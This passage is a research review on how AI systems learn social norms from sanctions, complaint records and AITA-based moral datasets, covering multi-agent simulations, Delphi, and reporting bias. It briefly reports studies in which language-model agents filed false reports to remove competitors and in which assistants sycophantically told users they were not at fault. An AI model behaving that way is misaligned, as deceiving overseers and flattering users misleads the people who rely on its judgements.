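Three learners in Oldenburg and Tan's work converged on shared rules even though they started with no established norms, and many of those rules were pointless. Each learner tried out possible norms and took the others' experiments as evidence. Oldenburg and Tan suggest adding sanctions in later work, because a sanction is both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply.

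### Agents that punish as the group does

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation centred on sanctions. There were no preset norms for the agents to discover. The agents at first acted more or less at random, and whatever pattern emerged in their punishments became the norm.

Vinitsky and colleagues use a Markov game, in which the next state of the world depends on the current state and on everyone's actions. Each agent sees part of the scene and receives its own reward. They add the *sanctioning opportunity*, an occasion on which one agent could punish another. Punishing counts as disapproval, and not punishing counts as approval. In their driving example, whenever another car is close enough to hear your horn, you either honk at it or approve of it.

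Every opportunity goes into a public record that all the agents can read. An entry has four parts, (i, j, c, z), where agent i could have punished agent j, c is the context as i saw it, and z is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval. Each agent uses these entries to train a classifier, Ψ, which takes a context and estimates the probability of disapproval. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the M entries:

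L = −(1/M) · Σ [z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c))]

The loss is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to what actually happened, and large when it assigns a low one. If an agent did punish, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

Punishments were much rarer than opportunities to punish, so Vinitsky and colleagues rebalanced the data. Each training batch contained 32 punishments and 1,024 cases of restraint, and the two groups had equal total weight, so one punishment counted as much as 32 cases of restraint. An estimate above 0.5 therefore means that the context looks more like those in which agents punished than those in which they held back, not that punishment is more likely than restraint.

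The agents also receive a small extra reward for punishing as the group does:

- +α if the agent punishes and Ψ(c) ≥ 0.5
- −β if the agent punishes and Ψ(c) < 0.5
- 0 if the agent does not punish

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so the penalty for punishing out of line was larger than the reward for punishing in line. Staying silent carried no penalty.

In the first environment, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if they all plant the same one. Half of the agents get twice the reward from red berries and the other half from green, while none get extra from blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the second environment, apples grow faster if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. In both environments,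 the agents therefore have to agree on a plan and get everyone to do their share.

Agents punish each other with a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for a while. Agents change colour to show those nearby what they last planted or cleaned, and turn grey when they have been eating without working.

Agents with a classifier earned more in total than agents without one in both environments. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to occupy more than half of the patches on average. Over ten runs of the clean-up game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the clean-up game, so the improvement must have come from hitting different targets rather than from punishing less.

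Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, their classifiers learned the pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. Someone studying the punishments could correctly infer that the group had a norm of planting blue, but not that any agent preferred blue berries.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tried training each classifier only on the sanctions its agent had directly observed. In the clean-up game, these agents did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with the public record, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples to learn from. This result favours learning from large shared records of complaint over learning from one person's experience, at least where everybody belongs to the same group.

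When the classifiers continued to learn throughout the clean-up game, the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell. To prevent this, Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifiers partway through training, after 50 million steps in the clean-up game and 100 million in the berry game. They suspect that once the agents stopped shirking, the record contained no new examples of anyone punishing a shirker, so the classifiers lost the ability to recognise shirking as an offence and the agents began shirking again.

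Vinitsky and colleagues offer another explanation. Agents occasionally punish at random while they are learning. When nearly everyone cooperates, most of these stray punishments hit cooperators, and the classifier may learn that cooperation is the offence. They could not establish which explanation was right. Either would be a problem for a program that learns from a continuing stream of complaints, because genuine breaches become rarer when a norm succeeds. Freezing the classifier avoids the problem but leaves the program unable to detect when a norm changes.

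### Do language-model agents learn from sanctions?

Recent experiments use language models as the agents. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where five to nine other agents follow a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag or moving only on certain turns, so that a model can't recall them from its training. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, then must complete tasks in new situations without breaking it.

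The best model succeeded in 55.3% of the tests. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. The models tested sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing other agents comply or be sanctioned. Further training improved their overall performance somewhat but barely improved their ability to learn from other agents.

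This is discouraging for learning from complaint, because a record of complaint consists entirely of sanctions against other people. It also conflicts with the conjecture by Leibo and colleagues that newcomers pick up norms by watching such sanctions, at least if current language models are a fair stand-in for newcomers. However, the red X comes with no explanation, and moving around a grid is not a strength of language models. A model may learn much more easily from a paragraph complaining about a rude neighbour.

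Other experiments, several of them reviewed in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), show that sanctions among such agents can be unreliable evidence of a norm. In one, agents built on Claude punished sparingly and did somewhat better for it, while agents built on Gemini punished too much and lost resources. How often agents punished therefore depended on the model as well as the norm. In another experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished those who punished cheating. A program that learned from these sanctions would infer a norm against punishing cheats.

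That experiment concerned *metanorms*, which are norms about how to respond to breaches. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) describes a version in which agents also punish anyone who fails to punish a breach. Under such a metanorm, silence is better evidence of approval, because staying silent about a breach risks punishment. Complaints become weaker evidence of what the complainant thinks, since some people will object only to protect themselves.

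*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) warns that similar behaviour in these simulations does not prove that agents share a norm, because they can behave alike for different reasons. Researchers therefore also need to find out what the agents expect of one another, as Bicchieri's definition would require.

### What the simulations have that real records lack

The most important difference is that Vinitsky and colleagues log every sanctioning opportunity, while a file of complaints contains only those that people took, so z is 1 in every entry. The cross-entropy loss then reduces to the average of −log Ψ(c), which a classifier can bring to zero by predicting disapproval of everything. To learn anything useful, the classifier also needs examples of conduct that people let pass, which have to come from a source other than the complaints.

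Even a complete log would not justify counting silence as approval, as Milgram's queue experiments showed. A person in a queue has little to gain from quarrelling with a stranger, and so may object but say nothing. Counting silence as approval does less harm in the simulation, because an agent there loses nothing by staying silent and the extra reward encourages it to punish wherever the group does.

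The simulated agents also all know which acts are sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues admit that a honk can be a warning about danger instead of a rebuke, though they think the context usually makes this clear. Their own agents sometimes use the beam to get a rival away from the food, and those hits are recorded as disapproval. Real complaints can also be dishonest. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that some language-model agents file false reports to get rid of competitors.

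Finally, the simulated agents carry visible evidence of what they have done, so anyone who meets a grey agent knows that it has been eating without working. But someone who reads a complaint usually has only the complainant's account of what happened.

Real complaints contain words, which gives them a large advantage over a beam or a red X. When a waiter shouts "You forgot the tip!", the observer can learn what the customer did wrong without comparing scolded customers with everyone else.

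## What have moral-judgment datasets taught language models?

Since 2020, researchers have turned several written records of disapproval into datasets for training and testing language models. They had to decide whose disapproval to count and how to reduce a paragraph of it to a label.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 stories from AITA and 626,714 verdicts from its commenters. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) combined the titles of 30,000 AITA posts with 74,000 other one-sentence situations from a confessions forum, an advice column and a set of short stories. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, wrote down the rules that each situation brought to mind, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The resulting dataset, Social-Chem-101, contains 292,000 of these "rules of thumb". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang,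 Hwang and colleagues, 2021) merged Social-Chem-101 with several smaller datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank and used it to train a model called Delphi. Other researchers use moderation logs, where the label on a comment is whether a moderator removed it.

| Dataset | Who judged | What the label records | Balance of good to bad | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples | AITA commenters, November 2018 to April 2019 | How many people gave each of five verdicts | 54% of verdicts blame the other party, 30% the author, 5% everyone and 9% nobody; 2% ask for more information | Many stories divide the commenters; the median story has eight verdicts |
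| Social-Chem-101 | 137 crowd workers, 89% of them white and nearly all long-term US residents | A grade from "very bad" to "very good", plus 11 other attributes | Includes praise and permission as well as blame | Workers guess what share of people would agree |
| Norm Bank | Mostly white, educated US crowd workers | Good, neutral or bad, or yes or no, with a short answer in words | Comes mainly from Social-Chem-101 | One answer per entry |
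| Removed comments | Moderators and automatic filters | Removed or left up | Depends on how many surviving comments the researchers add | Usually unknown, because one moderator decides |

Only the AITA verdicts and the removals are sanctions that somebody imposed on a real person. For Social-Chem-101, Forbes and colleagues asked workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. The workers weren't objecting to anyone, so their answers are more like survey responses than complaints. Unlike people who file complaints, they also wrote that some things are fine, such as turning down an invitation that doesn't interest you.

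*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many of the AITA situations have few rules of thumb, and that most have rules supporting only one side. To represent both sides, the researchers had to write opposing rules by replacing words such as "okay" with their opposites.

The workers' estimates of agreement are also guesses at how many people hold a norm, not counts. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers rate each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states expected slightly more agreement than others did.

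Researchers who use removed comments have to contrast them with comments that stayed up. Some of the comments that stayed up also broke the rules, but no moderator saw them, so a model trained on both sets will learn to treat some breaches as acceptable.

### From a story to a label

In one story from Scruples, a salesperson in an insurance company's uniform, carrying flyers, knocked at the narrator's door. The narrator opened it, said "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor could speak, and closed it. A friend thought this was rude. The narrator thought a quick refusal saved everybody time, and asked AITA.

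Lourie and colleagues used a program to process the posts. The tag "AITA" in a title means the event happened, while "WIBTA" ("would I be") means the author is only considering it. Authors sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, so the program retrieved the original text from a copy that a bot saves in the thread. It then searched the direct replies for five abbreviations. YTA ("you're the asshole") counted against the author, NTA ("not the asshole") against the other party, ESH ("everyone sucks here") against everyone, and NAH ("no assholes here") against nobody. INFO was a request for more information. For this story the program counted seven verdicts, all NTA, so the label is "other".

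That label means the salesperson was in the wrong, but it's doubtful that seven people thought so. NTA literally means only that the author wasn't at fault. Commenters who thought nobody was at fault could have written NAH, but some may not have bothered with the distinction. If the commenters did mean to blame someone, it might have been the friend, the only person in the story who criticised the author. A model trained on this example may learn that the salesperson broke a norm by knocking, when the commenters may have meant only that people don't have to listen to a salesperson.

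An ordinary complaint comes from the person who feels wronged, but on AITA the accused usually tells the story and chooses what to include. That could be one reason verdicts against the other party outnumber verdicts against the author by almost two to one. Another could be that people who worry about having been rude are more considerate than average, and the votes fit either explanation.

Lourie and colleagues counted comments, but the forum takes its official verdict from the comment with the most upvotes when voting closes. Researchers who treat this verdict as the consensus are relying on one comment, which may have gained votes by being early or funny. The official verdict also doesn't show whether commenters were unanimous or narrowly split.

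For Social-Chem-101, Forbes and colleagues took the AITA titles from Lourie and colleagues' data but did not use the community's votes. A worker who received the salesperson's story would have seen only that somebody closed a door in his face, with no mention of the uniform, the flyers or the friend.

### Predicting a divided verdict

A typical story has eight verdicts, so the majority depends partly on chance. If 60% of the community would blame the other party and 40% the author, a random sample of eight would show a majority against the author about 17% of the time and a tie another 23%. Even a model that predicted the community's view perfectly would therefore get many of these labels wrong.

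Lourie and colleagues therefore trained models to predict how the votes divide. Most such models output a single probability for each verdict. A figure of 0.5 could mean that the model expects the community to split evenly, or that it expects near-unanimity but cannot tell on which side. To separate the two, Lourie and colleagues used a pair of standard distributions:

p ~ Dirichlet(α)

Y ~ Multinomial(p, N)

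Here Y is the number of votes for each verdict, N is the total number of votes, and p is the share of the whole community that would choose each verdict. The model reads the story and outputs α, a positive number for each verdict. Its predicted share for a verdict is that verdict's α divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum means more confidence about the split. With two verdicts, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both predict 50% for each, but the first treats every possible split as equally likely, while the second puts most of the probability near an even split.

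The models of 2020 did badly on the full stories. Lourie and colleagues measured their average F1 score across the five verdicts. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored about 0.30, while people scored 0.49. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a model that matched the community's views perfectly would score only 0.71, because of the sampling luck described above.

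The same kind of model did much better on a simpler task. Lourie and colleagues paired one-line actions from the stories and had five crowd workers choose the less ethical action in each pair. For example, all five judged asking a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. RoBERTa scored 0.78 on these pairs, against 0.80 for people. Lourie and colleagues concluded that models struggled more with following a complicated story than with basic ethical judgements. Later models follow stories far better, but small samples and real disagreement still limit how well they can score.

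### Delphi and its critics

Delphi was the most ambitious attempt to teach a model morality from such data. Its training set, the Norm Bank, has 1.7 million entries, about 1.5 million of them from Social-Chem-101. But Social-Chem-101 has only 292,000 rules, and Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn its material into questions and answers, so the Norm Bank probably contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements. They built Delphi by further training a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on common-sense questions. In October 2021 they put a demonstration online, which received more than four million queries.

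Delphi handled small changes of context well. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On Norm Bank entries held back from training, its answers matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 without examples. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported 79.5% for GPT-4 in a later version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They take these gaps as a sign that AI systems need explicit moral teaching.

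Results on the Norm Bank suggest that language models had already learned much of its content before they saw its examples. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included up to 30 examples. Delphi scored 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, and the other 99.9% added only about six points. Thirty examples can't cover everyday morality, so the models had probably picked up most of what they needed from general text and learned from the examples what kind of answer the workers gave. A high score on the Norm Bank is therefore weak evidence of how much a model learned from it.

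Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues report that it misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where a person would see at once that the harm outweighs the benefit. Delphi answered "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, although many people there find it offensive. To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues generated about 8,000 statements combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class.

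When Jiang and colleagues changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it ought to treat them. A user would not have known which of these an answer from Delphi described.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued that the project would remain flawed however accurate the models became. Some of their objections concern the data. Asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgement. Three of the datasets behind the 2021 version drew much or all of their material from AITA, and most of the annotators whose backgrounds are known were white Americans. At best, a model trained on such data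 reproduces the views of one population at one time.

Their deeper objection is to the task. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgements without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that responds to whatever anyone types with verdicts such as "it's wrong" is issuing moral prescriptions, whatever its makers intend. They also reject a crowd's average opinion as a good moral guide, since in parts of Europe, for instance, a majority holds anti-Roma views. A crowd can guess the weight of an ox quite accurately because the ox has a weight, but Talat and colleagues see no comparable fact behind an average of moral opinions. Finally, nobody is clearly responsible for Delphi's verdicts. The crowd workers judged other cases and have no control over the model, and it makes no sense to hold the model responsible.

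In 2025, Jiang and colleagues conceded much of this. They now describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, and they do not necessarily endorse the Norm Bank's contents. They defend mixing morals with manners by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between the two, though that argument hardly applies to judgements about allergies. They still prefer to start from examples, partly because simple rules conflict (a lie can protect someone's feelings) and partly because examples leave less room for the researchers' own values.

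But Jiang and colleagues no longer think examples are enough. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of cases, and later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. They collected new judgements on queries that Delphi had got wrong and trained an improved version, which disagreed with 0.7% of the human rights statements instead of 1.3%. They also built a hybrid system that breaks an event into parts, gathers Delphi's verdicts on them, adds verdicts based on ten explicit principles such as "do not kill", and searches for the most consistent overall answer.

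The hybrid should make fewer absurd mistakes, but somebody has to choose its ten principles, which brings back some of the discretion Jiang and colleagues hoped to avoid. Both corrections leave open who is responsible for a bad verdict.

### The same dilemma in other words

More recent work mostly uses AITA to test general-purpose models. If a model has learned a norm, its verdict should depend on what happened and not on how somebody phrased it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this on 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025, a period they chose to reduce the chance that the models had seen the posts in training. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1,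 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then gave 129,156 verdicts on the results.

Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since repeated runs on the unedited posts gave different verdicts for 4% to 13% of them. Point-of-view edits, which retold the story in the third person or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Removing the jargon may explain part of this effect, because a model that recognises an AITA post may also have learned that most AITA verdicts favour the author.

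Some rewrites added a sentence meant to sway the model's judgment. Models blamed authors more when the authors mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted, or admitted having reacted this way before. Models also often judged authors more harshly when they insisted that they had done nothing wrong. Not all of these shifts are errors, because repeated behavior is evidence about a person, but the shifts caused by changing the point of view are harder to justify.

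The way the researchers asked the question also affected the verdicts. In a smaller study of 1,200 stories and rewrites, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave no instructions. The two versions with instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three matched in 35.7% of cases. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. The sample included equal numbers of stories for four verdicts, so it overrepresented "nobody is at fault" cases, which change most easily. Another model also had to translate the free-form answers into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

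Emotional wording also changes models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used 4,678 AITA situations from Social-Chem-101 for which the workers had expected agreement of about half or less. GPT-5.1 added a positive or negative emotion to each situation. In one, for example, a parent cut off a teenage daughter's internet "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models then rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7.

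Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, at +1.21 and −1.15 points. It was much weaker for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for Gemini, positive emotions slightly lowered the ratings. Remorse, though a negative emotion, made acts seem more acceptable. On a separate set of cases about what people deserve, adding emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims up to 20% of the time.

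An emotion can be morally relevant, since a parent who enjoys punishing a child is different from one who regrets it. But human annotators' judgments did not shift in the same systematic way as the models', so the models were not simply copying how people respond to emotional cues.

Emotional content unrelated to the situation being judged can also shift a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short passages, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, to four models' instructions before asking for a verdict. On 500 Norm Bank situations, the average shift in a verdict's probability ranged from 6 to 48 percentage points, depending on the condition, and unpleasant passages made "wrong" more likely. On 250 AITA posts, the shifts reached 28 points but had no consistent direction. Three of the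 four models were small, with three or four billion parameters, so the largest shifts may not be representative of the assistants that most people use.

Models also disagree with each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, selected the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which commenters were most divided. GPT-4.1 cleared the post's author and blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51%. When the models then debated in pairs, replying at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3% of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to go along with whichever model had answered first, so two models may agree because of the order in which they answered.

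### When the user is at fault

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually describe their own part in it, just as authors on AITA do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants would tell users they were wrong. They gave 11 models 2,000 AITA posts with the official verdict "You're the Asshole". On average, the models said the user was not at fault in 51% of cases.

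Some of that 51% may be reasonable disagreement. Cheng and colleagues treat these posts as cases of clear consensus, but a post can receive an official verdict even when the vote was divided. They also included no posts in which the community had cleared the author, so this test can't show how often models blame people whom AITA would excuse. Even so, half is a large share. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mention a related finding by Cheng and others that disagreement with the forum can't explain. When given opposing versions of the same conflict, models endorsed both sides in nearly half of AITA cases.

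Ignorance of the norm is probably not the main cause either. For their later experiments, Cheng and colleagues made two versions of one model. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants and the other did not, so the same underlying model could behave either way. A likelier cause is that companies train assistants partly on users' approval, and users liked being told they were right. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

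The flattery also affected how people saw the conflict. In one experiment, 800 people each talked to one of the two versions about a real quarrel from their past. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The assistants had access to a huge record of strangers telling people they were wrong, but their training also rewarded them for pleasing the user, and in these tests they often did that instead of telling users they were wrong.

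### What agreement with AITA shows

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen cases. High agreement with AITA verdicts can be misleading. In a sample of the Scruples data, 54.4% of verdicts blame only the other party and 8.9% blame nobody, so a program that ignored every story and always cleared the author would agree with 63% of verdicts. A useful test has to report how far a model exceeds that rate and how well it does on the minority of stories where the author is at fault.

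AITA data is also limited by who uses the forum. It has 2.8 million visitors a week, but its commenters choose to judge strangers, write in English, and use names that reveal little about who they are. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers, which came from Reddit and professional columnists, probably reflect American norms. A model that matches AITA's judgments could be badly wrong about families in Lagos or Osaka, and more AITA posts would not reveal the error.

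The verdicts are not independent either. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, partly to make the judgements more independent, but people replying directly can still read the other replies first. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured how such exposure affects people's judgements. Their 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas from a set of 135 AITA posts, which had 54,827 verdicts between them. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. They then saw how the forum had divided (its controversy), how certain each side had sounded, both, or neither, and answered again.

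No participants were given any arguments, but some were shown how the forum had divided, how certain each side was, or both. Among those shown neither, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant switched verdict or became less confident. That rose to 15.9% among those shown how the forum had divided, 10.6% among those shown how certain each side was, and 12.1% among those shown both. Confidence also rose more often among participants shown this information. Of the judgements where confidence could still rise, it did so in 8.6% without the information and in between 21% and 26% with it.

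When participants saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move towards a side that was more certain. When they also saw how the forum had divided, the other side's certainty no longer had a clear association with their answers, but those whose own side was more certain still tended to weaken their views less. People in the minority kept their view more often if their side sounded at least as sure as the majority. The participants saw percentages rather than a thread of comments, so the size of these effects may differ on the forum itself. But if the effects carry over, seven matching verdicts on the salesperson contain fewer than seven independent opinions, and a model trained on the tally will be too confident about what the community thinks.

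The stories are also self-selected. A story could end up in Scruples only if somebody had a conflict, doubted their own part in it or wanted backing, wrote it up and left it online. Lourie and colleagues checked 625 posts by hand and found 56% unusable, for reasons such as being deleted or too short. Some posters may delete a story because they dislike the verdict, which would remove cases where the poster was at fault.

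Lourie and colleagues chose AITA partly because books tend to misrepresent the situations people meet in ordinary life, but a forum where people ask whether they were wrong has its own bias. A man who pushes into a queue without thinking about it will not ask strangers to judge him, and neither will someone who waited their turn. The stories people do post are often ones where a norm is unclear or two norms conflict. Agreement on those stories is a demanding test of whether a model can predict this community's verdicts, but it shows little about the norms that people keep or break without thinking.

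## What is lost when violations are recorded and compliance is not?

People rarely write about a queue in which everyone waited their turn. If a traveller pushes in, someone may describe it in a blog post, a complaint or an AITA thread, but the hundreds who went to the back that day leave nothing for a program to read. Most writing leaves out ordinary events in this way. Computer scientists first measured the omission with plain facts, where anyone can check the text against the world.

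### Why people leave out the ordinary

*Reporting bias* is the tendency of text to mention the unusual and leave out the ordinary. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, give the example of fire, which the English Wikipedia calls cold 238 times and hot only 173 times, though some of the mentions of cold fire are presumably titles of novels and songs. Readers already know that fire is hot, so writers seldom mention it.

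In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Software can make the distortion worse. Knext, a program that extracted general knowledge from a different collection of books, news and blogs, produced 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person may be on time.

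Their explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore skip whatever the listener already expects. They also prefer to talk about things that matter to them. A report on a forest fire will mention the people and homes lost, but probably not the chipmunks. Unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's arm, also go unmentioned.

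People don't mention compliance with norms because they expect it, and they don't mention petty breaches because those are dull. A traveller whose suitcase sticks out into the queue may annoy everyone who steps around it, but few of them will write about it.

### Do larger models recover what text omits?

A language model does not have to reproduce the word counts in its training text, and larger models have been much more accurate than the counts. Much of the early evidence concerns the colours of objects. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, noted that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. They asked people about the usual colours of 521 common objects and found that the predictions of small language models were closer to the text than to people's answers.

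A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave much larger models the same test in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*. Choosing the colour mentioned most often with an object in Google Books, the frequency method, gives the right answer for 36.3% of the objects. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM reached 64.9% after seeing five examples. For objects with a single usual colour, it reached 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the frequency method. Liu and colleagues note that longer passages may state the ordinary colour outright, so the models may have learned it from those statements rather than inferred it.

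In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023. The models almost always rated a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, as likelier than an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was likelier, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias is one cause, because how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

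Newer evidence comes from models that work with both images and text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that people are more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind a field. They estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in a very large web collection described where one thing was in relation to another, and about as few mentioned that something was absent. Models trained on such captions were poor at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this, but annotations that researchers collected specifically to supply the missing information did help. The paper examined the training data of models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

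GPT-4.5 closely predicted Americans' ratings of everyday conduct in the study by Strimling and colleagues, so models learn many norms that text seldom states. They probably can't learn how often people follow those norms if nobody recorded it. For example, if nobody counted how many travellers queued properly at a station last year, no model can recover the number from text.

General models also learn from much more than complaints. Romero and Razniewski found that books for children aged one to six state basic facts, such as the colour of an alligator, about five times as often per word as general web text does. These books presumably also tell children to wait their turn, but a program trained only on complaints doesn't learn from them.

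### Why complaint counts do not rank norms

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where a language model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" should match the coin's only if the writer always reports the outcome. With complaints, the chance that anyone reports a breach varies by norm and tends to be highest for the norms people break least.

Take three norms at a railway station, with invented figures and 10,000 occasions on which somebody could break each one.

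| Norm | How often people break it | Breaches | Share of breaches that someone reports | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: keep your bag off the next seat | 30% | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Middling: don't push into the queue | 10% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Strong: don't hit the staff | 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 9 |

A program that ranked these norms by complaints would put queue-jumping first and hitting the staff last, well behind bags on seats. The number of complaints is

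complaints = N × b × r

where N is the number of occasions, b is the share on which somebody breaks the norm, and r is the share of breaches that somebody reports. A file of complaints supplies only the product. Even if the program knew that there were 10,000 occasions, 200 complaints could mean that people broke the norm 2% of the time and somebody reported every breach, or that everybody broke it every time and hardly anyone minded.

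A stronger norm usually raises r and lowers b, and these changes have opposite effects on the number of complaints. Suppose a norm's strength, s, runs from 0 to 1, people break it on a share 1 − s of occasions, and they report a share s of the breaches. The number of complaints per occasion is then s(1 − s). This is zero when there is no norm, rises to 0.25 when s is 0.5, and falls back to zero when everybody complies. Norms with strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 both produce 0.09 complaints per occasion. Real norms won't follow this formula, but the count will fall as a norm gets stronger whenever breaches decline proportionally faster than the reporting rate rises.

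Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the norm against queue-jumping grew stronger, so that people broke it only 1% of the time and reported half of the breaches, complaints would fall from 200 to 50. If it weakened, so that people broke it 40% of the time and reported 1% of the breaches, complaints would fall to 40. A program could not determine from the decline alone whether the norm had strengthened or weakened. The simulated agents in the work by Vinitsky and colleagues may have had a related problem when they seemed to forget that shirking was an offence once it became rare.

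The share of breaches that draw a complaint ranks the three norms correctly (2%, 20% and 90%), but calculating it requires a count of the breaches that drew no complaint. Even this share depends on more than the norm, as Milgram's queue experiments showed.

The example also assumes that each breach produces at most one complaint, which is reasonable for a company's complaint file but not for general text. Gordon and Van Durme compared their phrase counts from web text with American accident statistics for 2006, which listed 4.3 million car crashes, 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. There were about 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. These ratios are rough, because the web text also covers other years and countries, but they show that a rare event can attract so much writing that it looks common. Murder is also rare and heavily written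 about. A program that used general text might therefore overestimate how often people break the strongest norms, while one that used a complaint file might barely detect those norms.

### What silence can mean

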